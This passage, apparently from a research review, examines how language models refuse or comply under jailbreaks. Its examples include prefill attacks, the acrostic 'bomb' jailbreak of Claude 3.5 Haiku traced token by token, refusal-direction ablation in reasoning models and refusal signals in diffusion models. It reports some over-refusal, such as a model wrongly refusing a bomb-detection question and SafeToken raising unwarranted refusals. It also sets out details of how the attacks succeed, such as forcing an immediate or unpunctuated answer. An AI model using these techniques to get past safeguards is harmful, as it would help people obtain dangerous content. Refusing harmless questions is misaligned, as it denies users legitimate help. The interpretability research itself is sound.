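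The safety heads also seemed to have different functions in different models. Deng and colleagues asked each model whether a request was harmful, with "Yes" meaning harmful. Removing the safety heads from Llama-2 reduced correct identification of harmful requests from 89% to 52%, which suggests that these heads help the model recognise harm. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing them made no difference, but amplifying them fivefold reduced correct identification from 97% to 45%. The researchers conclude that Qwen's safety heads control refusal. Amplifying them may have made the model answer "No" to refuse the request rather than to classify it as harmless. The same ambiguity complicated the steering experiments by Zhao and colleagues.

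Kwon switched off each of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B in turn, and none of these removals reduced refusals. This seems to conflict with the idea that some heads are important for safety, but Kwon tested plain harmful requests without a prefill, which the model refused every time. If refusal is much more likely than compliance, removing one head may narrow the gap without changing the answer. During a prefill attack that succeeds only some of the time, many requests are close to the boundary between refusal and compliance, and the same small change could make the model comply. The models were also different, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

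Deng and colleagues then used the opposition between the heads to steer the output. At each generation step, they ran the model normally, once more with the safety heads amplified, and once more with the continuation heads amplified. They combined the resulting token scores:

$$z = z_{\text{normal}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{safety}} - z_{\text{continuation}})$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. A token gains if the safety heads favour it more than the continuation heads do. In Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced successful attacks on two sets of requests from 36% to 9% and from 68% to 7%. The same procedure with random heads reduced them only to 30% and 67%. There was some cost to ordinary use, as Qwen's score on a test of following instructions fell from 72.5% to 61.6%.

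### Small models and matched phrases

Kwon counted a reply as a refusal if it contained one of a fixed list of phrases. This can miscount in both directions, since a model might avoid the phrases without giving harmful help, or include a warning and then give the help anyway. To check the main result, Kwon examined 50 prefilled replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Of the 48 without a refusal phrase, 45 contained harmful content. When Kwon added the harm direction, however, many replies without a refusal phrase were harmless evasions. Phrase matching therefore seems reliable for the attack, but it probably understates how much adding the direction reduced harm.

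Model size is a more serious limitation. Kwon ran the full set of interventions only on models with 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, the prefill was less effective, leaving refusals at 24%. Cutting early attention to the prefill reduced harmful content from 16% to zero, compared with 23% after the matched cut elsewhere, so harmful content still depended on the prefill. Unlike in the smaller models, however, refusals did not rise.

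The models in the other two experiments had at most about 8 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues also turned off written reasoning in both Qwen models, so their Qwen results do not show what happens when a model can reconsider a request in writing before answering.

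## A jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku traced token by token

In a prefill attack, someone else writes the compliant opening, so the model may not treat it as its own text. That doubt doesn't arise in the jailbreak Lindsey and colleagues traced, because Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the opening itself. Anthropic released the model for commercial use in October 2024 as its lightweight production model.

The prompt hides the word "bomb" in the first letters of four unrelated words. It tells the model to put the letters together, explain how to make what they spell, and answer immediately without reasoning step by step. The model writes the hidden word, begins a new sentence with "To make a bomb," and gives brief, partial instructions. It declines to give details only in the next sentence, which begins with "However."

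### The direct request as a baseline

When a user asks the same question plainly, Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses from its first word, "I". Lindsey and colleagues built an attribution graph for that token, in which features for bombs and weapons combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb. These activate general harmful-request features, which lead to refusal, as they did for the bleach-and-ammonia advertisement.

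Combining the object with the action matters because some questions about bombs are harmless. For example, the model will answer a plain question about how to detect one. The researchers used how strongly the features activated in the direct refusal as a baseline for the jailbreak.

### Spelling the word without representing it

The model's first token in the jailbreak is "BOMB", the hidden word. The attribution graph shows that separate features extract the initial of each of the four words and promote outputs with that letter in the right place. The model does not combine the results into a representation of the whole word. Each path adds to the score of "BOMB", and together they make it the most likely output.

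The model's spelling mistakes fit this account. It almost always gets the first three letters right, but about 10% of the time it writes something like "BOMBO". These mistakes would be surprising if the model had identified the word before writing it.

Before the first token of the reply, two features related to harmful requests or refusals were active around the assistant header, but at only about 2% of their baseline strength. A less specific feature that often accompanies refusals reached 30%. Refusals of plain harmful requests form at this point, but in this jailbreak a constraint that acted only at the start of the reply would have had very little signal to act on.

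### Recognising the subject but not the request

Once "BOMB" was in the text, the model no longer had to decode anything. Features for bombs and explosives became active, but the features for making a bomb did not. Lindsey and colleagues found two plausible harm-related features on this token, at about 30% and 10% of their highest levels in the direct refusal. The words "To make a bomb" then came mainly from copying, grammar and the usual form of an answer to a "how to" question. The graphs for these words had no strong path towards refusal.

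Lindsey and colleagues suggested that the model had represented the subject and the demand for instructions separately, and that its attention heads had failed to combine them. To test this, they activated one of the missing "make a bomb" features on the word "BOMB", at ten times the strength it reached later in the reply. This raised the harmful-request features from 3% to 70% of their baseline strength. The most likely next word changed from "To", with a probability of 87%, to "I", with a probability of 85%, and the model refused immediately.

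As a comparison, the researchers activated features that respond to bombs more generally. Even at 50 times normal strength, one of these raised the probability of "I" to only 6%, and no strength they tried made refusal the most likely outcome. Refusal therefore depended on something closer to recognising what the user wanted than on more activity in features about explosives.

This is good evidence for late recognition in the first part of the reply, because the refusal mechanism responded once it received the missing input. But a tenfold activation is far outside the normal range, so the experiment does not show that an ordinary level would have stopped the reply. A few tokens later, the same kind of feature became active without any intervention, and the model usually continued the reply.

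### Where the model commits

After the model has written "To make a bomb," the two relevant features reach roughly 80% of their baseline strength. The graph now contains one path towards refusing and another towards continuing the explanation. Lindsey and colleagues estimated how likely the model was to switch to refusing at several points from here on.

| Point in the reply | Chance of turning back |
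|---|---|
| After "To make a bomb," | About 5% refuse at once |
| One word into the instructions | About 30% of completions back out |
| Within the list of ingredients | Less than 1% at each position reported |
| After the full stop | About 83% begin "However", "But" or "I" |

The 5% figure counts only immediate refusals, while the 30% figure includes completions that refer vaguely to some chemicals and then decline to name them, so the rise does not mean that the constraint became stronger. If nearly all the replies that do not refuse immediately begin the instructions with the same word, the total chance that the model refuses at some point after "To make a bomb," is about a third (5% plus 30% of the remaining 95%).

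After naming the first ingredient, the model almost never breaks off the list before the end of the sentence or clause. The researchers examined each plausible alternative token by hand and found that the model had a greater than 99% chance of continuing the list at each of the four positions they describe. Even if the chance of breaking off were 1% at each position, about 96% of replies would continue past all four.

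The first ingredient is therefore the best estimate of the commitment point. It is only an estimate because the researchers mostly inspected next-token probabilities and did not resample the reply from every position. Several tokens before that point, the model had already represented the request as one about making a bomb, and it still had a substantial chance of switching to a refusal. So late recognition explains why the model started to comply, but not why it went on to commit.

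In this second stage, the constraint is better described as outweighed. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, attributes the failure partly to tension between safety mechanisms and grammatical coherence. Once the model begins a sentence, many features favour finishing it consistently and grammatically. This helps with ordinary writing, but here it favoured completing the instructions.

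Lindsey and colleagues also report that refusal features favoured ending the sentence early, which would have allowed a refusal to begin, but that doing so would have been ungrammatical. If so, the constraint still had some influence after the commitment point. They describe interventions on the decoded word and at the end of the sentence, but they did not remove the refusal features in the middle of the list to measure how much those features contributed there.

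When the researchers replaced one word of the acrostic with another that had the same initial, the model refused with high probability after "To make a bomb,". The hidden message had not changed, which suggests that refusing and continuing were closely matched, as they could be if the safety constraint was active but outweighed. The result is also a reason not to treat the 5% figure as a general property of the model.

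### What happens at the end of a sentence

After the full stop, "However" has a probability of 59%. Harmful-request features help to promote it, in combination with "new sentence" features, which are active on full stops. The harmful-request features receive input from the "make a bomb" features on the model's own earlier words. A separate group of refusal features makes "However" less likely and a direct refusal beginning with "I" more likely.

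Lindsey and colleagues tested the role of the "new sentence" features by setting them to zero in two versions of the same experiment. In one, they froze attention, so each position drew the same amount from every earlier position as in the original run. In the other, they let the model recalculate its attention after the change.

With attention frozen, the probability of "However" fell to 7% and that of "I" rose to 81%. The model still refused, but in different words. With attention free to change, the model continued the instructions, and the first word of the continuation had a probability of 98%.

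The difference suggests that the "new sentence" features enable refusal mainly by changing where the model attends. Information about the harmful request could still reach the position where the model chose its next word when attention was frozen, but it may no longer have arrived in a form that could produce a refusal once attention could change. The attribution graph could not show this step because it treats attention as fixed.

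The earlier failure now has two possible explanations. The constraint might be active in the middle of a sentence but too weak to overcome the pressure to finish it grammatically. Or the model's recognition of harm might not fully affect its choice of the next word until the sentence ends, which would be closer to a repeated check at regular points. The 5% and 30% figures show that the model could stop complying between sentence endings, so a check confined to full stops cannot be the whole explanation. The attention experiment suggests that recognizing harm affects the next word more at those endings. But the experiment does not fully separate the two explanations, because removing the "new sentence" features may also make the model treat the sentence as unfinished, which would strengthen the pressure to continue.

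A sentence ending was also not enough by itself. The model wrote a full stop after "BOMB" and then began the instructions. The grammar allowed it to change course there, but it had not yet recognised the request. By the second full stop, it had recognised the request and could start a new sentence.

The model's behaviour also showed that sentence endings matter. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for a reply without punctuation, the jailbreak became somewhat more effective, and in their example the model never switched to refusing. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* similarly found that discouraging models from ending a sentence increased the amount of harmful text before a refusal. Refusing at the next sentence may cut short a long set of instructions, but it offers little protection when one sentence contains the harmful information.

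### A refusal that kept going

The tendency to finish a sentence once it has begun can also sustain a refusal. Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey describe an example in Anthropic's April 2025 *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results. They tried a simpler disguise, a prompt that gave the letters of "bomb" separately and in order. They expected its results to fall between those of the direct request and the successful jailbreak, but the model refused it from the first word and seemed to refuse it more often than the direct request.

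The graph for this refusal contained no features specific to making a bomb. Bomb features fed directly into harmful-request features, and the word "make" contributed little. Chen and Lindsey therefore replaced "make" with "detect", which turned the prompt into a harmless safety question. The model still refused, and wrongly implied that the user had asked about creating explosives. It answered the same question when the user asked it plainly and when the acrostic hid the word "bomb".

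The researchers then traced why the model had written "creating". The graph pointed to two influences, the subject of bombs and the sentence's opening as a refusal. After "I do not provide", the model had to name something it would decline to do, and creating a bomb was a plausible choice even though the user had not asked for it.

Interventions supported this explanation. When the researchers strongly suppressed the features for saying "bomb", the sentence became a refusal to identify or detect particular people or groups, which Claude also declines to do. When they strongly suppressed the features for an assistant refusing, the sentence named bomb detection, which correctly described the user's question but is not something Claude normally refuses to discuss.

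The refusing words therefore influenced what came next, much as refusing openings did in base models, but they do not explain why the model started to refuse. Most of the input to the early harmful-request features came from error nodes, which represent the parts of the original model's activity that the more interpretable replacement model fails to reproduce. Chen and Lindsey speculate that separated letters resemble jailbreaks that the model learned to refuse in training, but they found no direct evidence for this.

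The follow-up also weakens part of the explanation for the successful jailbreak. During the jailbreak, the model recognised a bomb but not a request to make one, and it didn't refuse. In the follow-up, it refused without any visible "make a bomb" features. The tenfold activation shows that supplying one of these features can produce a refusal, but they are evidently not necessary for every refusal about bombs. Their absence therefore doesn't fully explain why the model failed to refuse after decoding the acrostic. Anthropic asks readers to treat the follow-up like early experiments a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

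### How far the case generalises

The detailed timeline comes from one prompt that works on one model, which is now two years old. Lindsey and colleagues limit their claims to the examples they studied and say that different jailbreaks probably use different mechanisms. They also chose examples where their method had revealed something interesting. The prompt told the model to answer immediately, so the case does not show what would happen if a model decoded the word in written reasoning before answering.

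Their method is better at explaining why a model produced a token than why it did not produce another. By default, an attribution graph leaves out inactive features and the reasons for their inactivity. This is a particular problem at the word "BOMB", where the question is why the model did not refuse. The researchers had to look for candidate features by hand and could have missed others.

A later method could address the missing attention step. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that determines how much attention one position pays to another:

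$$s = x_q^\top W x_k$$

Here $x_q$ is the activation at the position doing the attending, $x_k$ is the activation at the earlier position, and $W$ is a matrix from the attention head. If each activation is approximately a sum of features, the score is a sum of contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. In a multiple-choice question given to Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features marking the correct answer increased attention to that option.

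Kamath and colleagues' method could test whether, in the jailbreak, "new sentence" features on the full stop increase attention to "make a bomb" features earlier in the reply. It could also show why the model did not connect the subject with the request when it first wrote "BOMB". Their examples do not include the jailbreak, and the method still requires manual inspection to find important inhibitory effects, in which one feature reduces attention to another.

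## Reasoning models: where the decision falls between the request and the answer

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, and formatting tokens mark where this reasoning begins and ends. The model can turn towards refusing or complying as it starts to reason, at any sentence in the reasoning, or as it moves from the reasoning to the answer. A start-only gate might operate twice, at the start of the reasoning and again at the start of the answer, and a repeated check would have many more steps at which to succeed or fail.

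Experiments on much the same small open models have located the safety failure at the first token of the reasoning, in its opening sentence, and at the last few tokens before the answer. Most of these models were distilled, meaning that developers trained them to imitate a larger model's text. DeepSeek made two of them by training Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 samples from its large reasoning model, R1. Yamaguchi and colleagues found no documented safety training for these two. By contrast, OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to recall written safety policies and reason about them before answering, a method called deliberative alignment.

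### How far the reasoning settles the answer

If a model decided before it began to reason, every chain of thought for the same request should lead to the same kind of answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this with 2,446 harmful and borderline requests. For each request, a model generated five chains of thought and five answers from each chain. A judge model scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). The researchers compared the standard deviation across all 25 answers to a request with the average standard deviation among answers that shared a chain.

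| Model | All answers to a request | Answers that share a chain |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of the fall in standard deviation is a statistical effect. If 24 of the 25 answers refuse and one complies by chance, the standard deviation across all of them is about 0.20, but the average within chains is only 0.08, because four of the five chains show no variation. The fifteenfold fall in GPT-OSS-20B is too large for this effect to explain. The results for individual requests are clearer still. For one request about identity theft, two of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's chains led to full compliance in all ten answers sampled from each, and the other three chains led only to refusals.

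When different chains of thought from the same prompt lead to opposite answers, the prompt alone did not determine the answer. The difference must come from the tokens the model sampled while reasoning.

To find where the outcome was settled, the researchers chose the 32 requests per model for which the chain of reasoning made the most difference. They cut each chain after successive sentences and let the model finish the reasoning and answer ten times from each cut. Variation in the outcome fell sharply early in R1-Distill-Llama-8B's chains, often after a single sentence, but declined gradually in GPT-OSS-20B's.

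Small differences in the distilled model's first sentence could change whether it refused or complied. For the identity theft request, an opening that described someone "asking me" how to do it led to refusal in all 15 continuations. An opening that described the model as "trying to figure out" how someone might do it gave an average compliance score of 0.98. The same two sentences had similar effects in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with scores of 0.13 and 1.00. Both models learned from R1's text, so they may have inherited this link between wording and response from it.

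In several other examples, the model also complied after recasting the request as its own problem and refused after mentioning that a user had asked. The pattern doesn't always hold, since one opening that began "I'm trying to figure out" scored only 0.18. But these examples show that the commitment point can come in the first sentence of the reasoning, well before the answer and before any harmful instructions.

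The contrast with GPT-OSS-20B may reflect a difference in training. Yamaguchi and colleagues propose that distillation may teach a model the form of deliberation without its full function, but they also point out that the two models differ in size. The requests differed too. The examples given for GPT-OSS-20B are mostly borderline, such as a post arguing for a ban on surrogacy, and a model might take longer to decide on those regardless of its training.

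The same study calculated two versions of a refusal direction for these models, one from the tokens at the end of the prompt and one from the tokens of the reasoning. On 24 requests that every model normally refused, ablating the prompt version raised R1-Distill-Llama-8B's average compliance score to 0.29, while ablating the reasoning version raised it to 0.89. In the other three models, ablating the prompt version was slightly more effective. The two versions generally pointed in quite different directions, so a monitor built on one could miss activity along the other. As in the original experiment on chat models, removing a direction at every token doesn't show when refusal depended on it.

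### A drop at the first token of the reasoning

In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that built J-Anchor, compared three distilled R1 models with ordinary chat models from the same families. They identified attention heads that contribute to refusal in the chat models and used them to derive a refusal vector for each layer. These vectors also worked in the reasoning models. On one set of requests, steering R1-Distill-Llama-8B along them reduced its rate of harmful replies from 45% to 21%, and steering against them raised it to 75%.

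Yang and colleagues then measured how strongly the activations at each token pointed along the vectors, averaged over layers. While processing a harmful request, the two kinds of model gave partly similar readings. At the first generated token, the chat model's reading stayed high and the reasoning model's fell sharply. They call this onset refusal collapse, and they measured it by how much the gap between the two models widened at that token, relative to the average size of their readings. Over 100 harmful requests, the gap widened by 189% for the 8-billion-parameter pair, 100% for the 14-billion pair and only 20% for the 7-billion pair.

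The comparison is imperfect because a chat model's first token usually begins an apology, while a reasoning model's first token begins a chain of thought, normally with "Okay" or "Alright". The distilled models used these openings even when they went on to refuse. A low refusal reading at the first token could therefore mean only that the model is about to reason rather than apologise.

R1-Distill-Llama-8B's reading collapsed the most on harmful requests, but it also dropped noticeably at the first token when the request was harmless. At least part of the collapse therefore probably reflects how that model starts to reason, which is another reason for caution. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's reading stayed comparatively stable on harmless requests.

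Interventions at the start of the reasoning are more informative. Yang and colleagues either forced the reasoning to open with a phrase about safety or added the refusal vectors at the first token only. They also trained a single artificial token, SafeToken, for that position, without changing the model's weights. The percentages are the share of replies to a standard set of harmful requests that were harmful.

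| Change at the start of the reasoning | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 37.4% |
| The word "Safety" | 20.1% | 4.5% |
| "Let's think about safety first." | 24.6% | 10.5% |
| Refusal vectors added | 15.0% | 7.4% |
| SafeToken | 4.8% | 2.2% |

Inserting one word, "Safety", prevented most of the harmful replies, which agrees with the experiments on opening sentences. But the word also gives the model a subject to reason about, so it might help even if the earlier drop didn't cause the failure. Adding the refusal vectors is a better test because it inserts no text. It shows that more refusal activity at this point can change the outcome, but it doesn't show that the activity was below normal before.

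When the researchers trained a token similar to SafeToken to go before the user's request instead of after it, harmful replies rose to 64.9% in the Qwen model and 41.9% in the Llama model. SafeToken also increased unwarranted refusals on a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 13.2% to 37.2% in the Qwen model and from 5.2% to 11.6% in the Llama model. Even with SafeToken, nearly a quarter of one set of disguised harmful requests succeeded against both models. Yang and colleagues suggest that such disguises make it harder for the models to recognise harm in the first place, which a token placed after the request would do little to correct.

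The activations at this first token already carry a good deal of information about the eventual answer. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained probes on these activations in GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-8B and two other reasoning models. Given one request that the model went on to refuse and one that it went on to comply with, the probes ranked them correctly between 84% and 95% of the time. A classifier given only the first token's text did little better than chance. The information appeared mainly near the end of the prompt, as it does in chat models.

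The probe's success is consistent with the finding that chains of thought can change the answer. Much of that success may come from distinguishing requests the model nearly always refuses from those it nearly always answers. The experiments with several chains per request showed what happens to requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers.

### A drop just before the answer

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, found the sharpest change at the end of the reasoning. They trained a probe to predict refusal from the last layer's activations at the final token before the answer, using harmful requests that a model refused and harmless requests that it answered. They applied the probe at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning, and called its output the refusal score.

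In models that often complied with harmful requests, the score rose during the reasoning and levelled off at about the same value as in safer models. It then fell abruptly over the formatting tokens that close the reasoning. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which were safer, showed little or no drop. Yin and colleagues conclude that the less safe models recognise the harm and intend to refuse, but that something suppresses this intention at the end of the reasoning.

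However, the plateau in the middle of the reasoning may reflect the harmful topic rather than an intention to refuse, because the probe, like the original refusal direction, may mix harmfulness with refusal. At the closing tokens, where the researchers trained it, the probe should predict the answer that follows. A model about to comply should therefore score low there, even if it settled on complying many sentences earlier. A probe trained only on harmful requests, some refused and some answered, would be easier to interpret.

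Puzzles with several possible answers make it easier to tell whether a probe is detecting a model's next word or its final answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reads activations just before a model's written reasoning names a wrong candidate, where the next word and the final answer differ. A similar test for refusal would read activations just before a model discusses complying, in reasoning that ends in refusal.

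Yin and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drop. They passed each attention head's output at the closing tokens to the probe separately, to see whether it raised or lowered the refusal score. A few heads lowered it strongly. Switching off 3% of the heads reduced harmful replies to below 10%.

That is good evidence that these heads promote compliance. It is weaker evidence about timing, because the ablation, as defined, removes a head's output at every position, not only at the closing tokens. The rate of harmful replies can also fall because the ablation damages the text. The researchers removed no more than 3% of heads when testing replies, because removing many could make generation collapse. A comparison with random heads, like the one Deng and colleagues made for prefill attacks, would help rule out damage as the cause.

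In another test, they cut the reasoning short by inserting its closing tokens early. The drop shrank and refusals became more common. Inserting these tokens doesn't directly change the weights or activations, so something in the later reasoning must have been pushing the model towards complying. The result is consistent with the constraint being outweighed by pressure that grows as the model works on the task.

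The proposed repair, Cliff-as-a-Judge, uses the size of the drop to choose training examples. For each example, it calculates a misalignment score:

$$\mathrm{MS} = I - I'$$

$I$ is the highest refusal score during the reasoning and $I'$ is the score at the end, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 gives a misalignment score of 0.7. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the 700 of 40,000 examples with the highest misalignment scores. Harmful replies on a standard test fell from 32% to 5%, compared with 2.5% after training on the full set. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, they fell from 31.2% to 3% with the smaller set and to 1% with the full set. The smaller set lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by 1 point or less, while the full set lowered them by 2 to 2.5 points.

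The reduction in training data is real, but it doesn't confirm the explanation. Requests with a large drop are ones the model identifies as harmful and is about to answer, and those would be useful training examples whatever caused the drop. Training on 700 random examples would show how much the selection contributed.

### Whether the findings conflict

All three sets of experiments include the two small distilled R1 models, so differences between models can't explain why the researchers locate the decision at different points. Differences in what they measured explain more. Yang and colleagues averaged over layers, used vectors from another model and looked at individual tokens around the start of the reasoning. Yin and colleagues used a probe on the last layer and rescaled every sequence to the same length, which would make a dip at a single token hard to see. Yamaguchi and colleagues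 located the decision by counting how continuations ended, without reading activations.

In *First Token Matters*, inserting SafeToken kept the refusal reading much higher throughout the reasoning, which implies that the reading is normally weak there. But *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* reports a refusal score in the middle of the reasoning that is about as strong as in safer models. The two papers can't be measuring the same inclination to refuse.

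Evidence from Ri and colleagues suggests that the high score in the middle mostly reflects the harmful subject. They measured how far apart the activations were, on average, in chains that ended in refusal and chains that ended in compliance. The gap was large at the first token, small through most of the reasoning and larger again at the end. If the high score reflected an active intention to refuse, the gap should have been large in the middle too. The comparison is only suggestive, because they studied different models and measured only the last layer.

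The resampling results are the most useful for finding the commitment point, because they show what the model goes on to do. When the first sentence already determines the answer, a drop at the closing tokens comes too late to be the decision, though it could be where the earlier commitment starts to affect the answer's wording. But the answer can't be settled that early for every request, because R1-Distill-Llama-8B's answers still varied after the researchers had fixed the whole chain. Some of that variation may be in how detailed the harmful answers were.

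A direct test would take requests with a large late drop in refusal score and resample from just before the closing tokens. If nearly every continuation complied, the model had already committed while its refusal score was still high. If many refused, the constraint probably failed at the closing tokens. The boundary between reasoning and answer can also matter in the other direction, since some prefilled models in Struppek and colleagues' survey wrote harmful reasoning and then refused in the answer.

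Two findings on GPT-OSS-20B also seem to conflict, but they come from different selections of requests. Ri and colleagues cut chains at a fifth of their length and sampled eight final answers from each. In all four models, the answers usually agreed, about as closely as if 95% fell on one side. Yamaguchi and colleagues saw a more gradual change in GPT-OSS-20B, but they had picked out requests for which the chain decided the outcome. Ri and colleagues pooled all requests, including many that were never in doubt, so the early agreement they found is compatible with slow decisions in a minority of cases.

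Turning on reasoning left the majority outcome unchanged for most requests, between 70% and 97% depending on the model and the kind of request. GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to refuse and the other three models more likely to comply, so no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests.

### Naming the rule and overriding it

Researchers can also look for the constraint in the text of the reasoning. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,018 chains of thought from four open reasoning models, using only chains that other researchers had labelled harmful or partly harmful. It sorted their 56,931 sentences into 16 categories by what each one contributes. "Refusal suppression", for example, covers sentences in which the model recognises that it should refuse but argues for complying anyway. "Performative safety" covers warnings that accompany harmful help. One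 sentence in that category reads "So maybe I should still discourage it but explain how it's done."

In another example, Mistral-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model that can also produce written reasoning, was asked for a fake passport. It wrote that people must respect every country's laws and that making a fake passport is a serious offence that can lead to prison, but then began to list materials and steps. Every later generation step could attend to the rule because the model had already written it down. Late recognition therefore can't explain this case, but an outweighed constraint can, and so can a habit of writing warnings.

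Such explicit overriding was uncommon. Only 296 sentences, or 0.5%, fell under refusal suppression, so at most 29% of the chains contained one. Kakkar and colleagues examined the five sentences before the model first turned to carrying out the harmful task. In 70% of the chains that reached this stage, those sentences contained no safety language and no excuse for complying. The constraint might have been inactive in these cases, or active without appearing in the text. In longer chains, the model might also have mentioned a concern before those five sentences and then dropped it.

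These proportions depend heavily on automated labelling. People labelled 691 sentences, with good agreement, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full set. The overall mix of human and model labels was similar, but this doesn't show that individual sentences were labelled correctly, and errors would matter most in a category as small as refusal suppression. The collection also leaves out chains that the original labels marked as safe, so it can't show how often naming a rule leads to a refusal.

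A model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what it will do, even when the reasoning discusses safety at length. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) asked people, language models and probes to predict whether a chain of thought would lead to a safe answer. In one example, the model wrote that the task was illegal and that it should not respond, then gave harmful instructions. A probe on the activations predicted outcomes better than any method that read the text. When predicting one model's answers, the probe scored 69 out of 100 on a measure that accounts for both safe answers missed and answers wrongly predicted to be safe, while GPT-4.1-nano scored 52. Computer science graduate students also did worse than the probe. Those who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they picked up irrelevant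 cues such as the length of the reasoning.

Reasoning can also justify a choice that it did not produce. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, steered reasoning models' activations to change whether they called a tool. This reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and test. The written reasoning often rationalised the new choice rather than contradicting it.

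Ri and colleagues tested whether particular passages affected the answer by finding places where the reasoning switched between favouring refusal and favouring compliance. They sampled 100 answers from just before each switch and 100 from just after it. About 74% of the switches came when at least 95% of the answers already fell on one side. In those cases, the reasoning appeared to reopen a question that was in effect already settled.

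In one model, however, the decision seems to have formed while the model was writing its reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that decides whether to intervene or stay silent, a task unrelated to refusing harmful requests. When the model reasoned first, a probe could read its decision reliably only near the end of the reasoning. When the model answered without reasoning, a probe could read the decision almost perfectly from the prompt.

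## Diffusion language models, where commitment is an explicit step

A diffusion language model predicts the missing words of a reply many times before it has fixed them all, whereas a token-by-token model predicts each word once and fixes it immediately. Researchers can therefore track how the likelihood of refusal words at a position changes between predictions, and then see which word the model puts there.

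### Filling in a masked reply

*Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced LLaDA, which, with Dream, is one of the two models that most of this research uses. In training, LLaDA learns to predict a random share of the tokens in a text, which are hidden behind a mask symbol. To write a reply, it starts from the user's request followed by a set number of masks, often 128 or 256.

Each denoising step is one pass through the model. The model predicts a token for every masked position, drawing on the whole sequence, including any later words that are already in place. A decoding rule then selects some of these positions, usually those where the model is most confident. If $C_t$ is the set of selected positions and $\hat{x}^i$ is the predicted token at position $i$, the update is

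$$x_{t-1}^{i} = \begin{cases}\hat{x}^{i} & \text{if } i \in C_t\\ x_t^{i} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $t$ counts down to zero. Positions outside $C_t$ keep what they had, which is either a mask or a token from an earlier step. As *DSL-LLaDA* (2026) points out, the model cannot correct a token after unmasking it, and it chooses the tokens within one step independently of each other. It could therefore fix "sorry" in one place and "Here" in another during the same step.

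Researchers can directly observe when the model fixes each token, but they still need resampling or an intervention to find the commitment point of the whole reply, when a harmful outcome becomes nearly certain.

### Measuring a refusal signal before commitment

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied prefill awareness, tracked refusal words through this process in *Beyond Token Positions*. They used the chat versions of LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion). To build a list of refusal words, they measured how much more probable each token was in the chat version than in the base version when both processed harmful requests, averaging over the first eight steps and the first eight positions. They kept the tokens with the largest increases, then dropped those that were also common when the model answered harmless coding problems.

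The refusal-token mass at a position is the total probability of all the words on the list:

$$m^i(t) = \sum_{v \in V_{\text{refusal}}} p(x^i = v \mid x_t)$$

The researchers called the signal active when this total exceeded the 95th percentile of its values on the coding problems. That threshold was 0.00589 for LLaDA and 0.00221 for Dream, so the signal can count as active when refusal words have well under 1% of the probability. Persistence is the longest run of consecutive steps with an active signal before the model fixes the token.

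In an invented example, LLaDA is about to fill the second position of a reply that will begin "Here are".

| Denoising step | Most likely token | Refusal-token mass | Signal active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sorry | 30% | Yes |
| 2 | sorry | 24% | Yes |
| 3 | are | 2% | Yes |
| 4 | are | 0.4% | No |
| 5 | are (fixed) | 0.1% | No |

The persistence is three steps. A refusal word was the most likely token for two of them, but the model never fixed it.

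### Signals that last and signals that fade

Wang and colleagues examined the first 16 positions of each reply. They measured the signal rate, which is the share of replies in which a refusal word was the most likely token at some point, and the commit rate, which is the share in which the model fixed a refusal word in place.

| Replies | Signal rate | Commit rate | Mean persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
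| LLaDA, safe | 100% | 98% | 21.3 steps |
| LLaDA, unsafe | 98% | 4.1% | 7.4 steps |
| Dream, safe | 100% | 100% | 18.8 steps |
| Dream, unsafe | 96% | 2% | 4.9 steps |

Refusal words were therefore leading candidates at some stage in nearly all the unsafe replies. Wang and colleagues conclude that these replies fail because the refusal signal is too weak or too brief to last until the model fixes the tokens. This is close to a case of a constraint being outweighed, and is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model detects the harm only after producing it.

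The signal rate may be inflated, however, because the lists contain some words that are rare in answers to coding problems but would be natural in a helpful answer to a harmful question. The LLaDA list includes "but", "information" and "provide", and the Dream list includes "really" and "Important". A better comparison would use harmless questions that call for an answer in prose.

The commit rates add little new information, because nearly all of these models' safe replies contain a standard apology. The difference in persistence is more informative, but the measure is inherently biased. If the model fixes "Sure" at the fifth step, the signal at that position cannot last 20 steps, so short persistence could be a result of early compliance rather than its cause. Averaging refusal-token mass over positions that were still masked avoids part of this problem, and this average was also higher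 in safe replies through the early and middle steps.

Li, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *DiffuGuard*, found a more direct sign of competition. When LLaDA processed a jailbreak prompt, a deep layer gave high probability to "sorry" at one position and "Here" at another within the same step. By the output layer, the model had moved towards either refusal or compliance.

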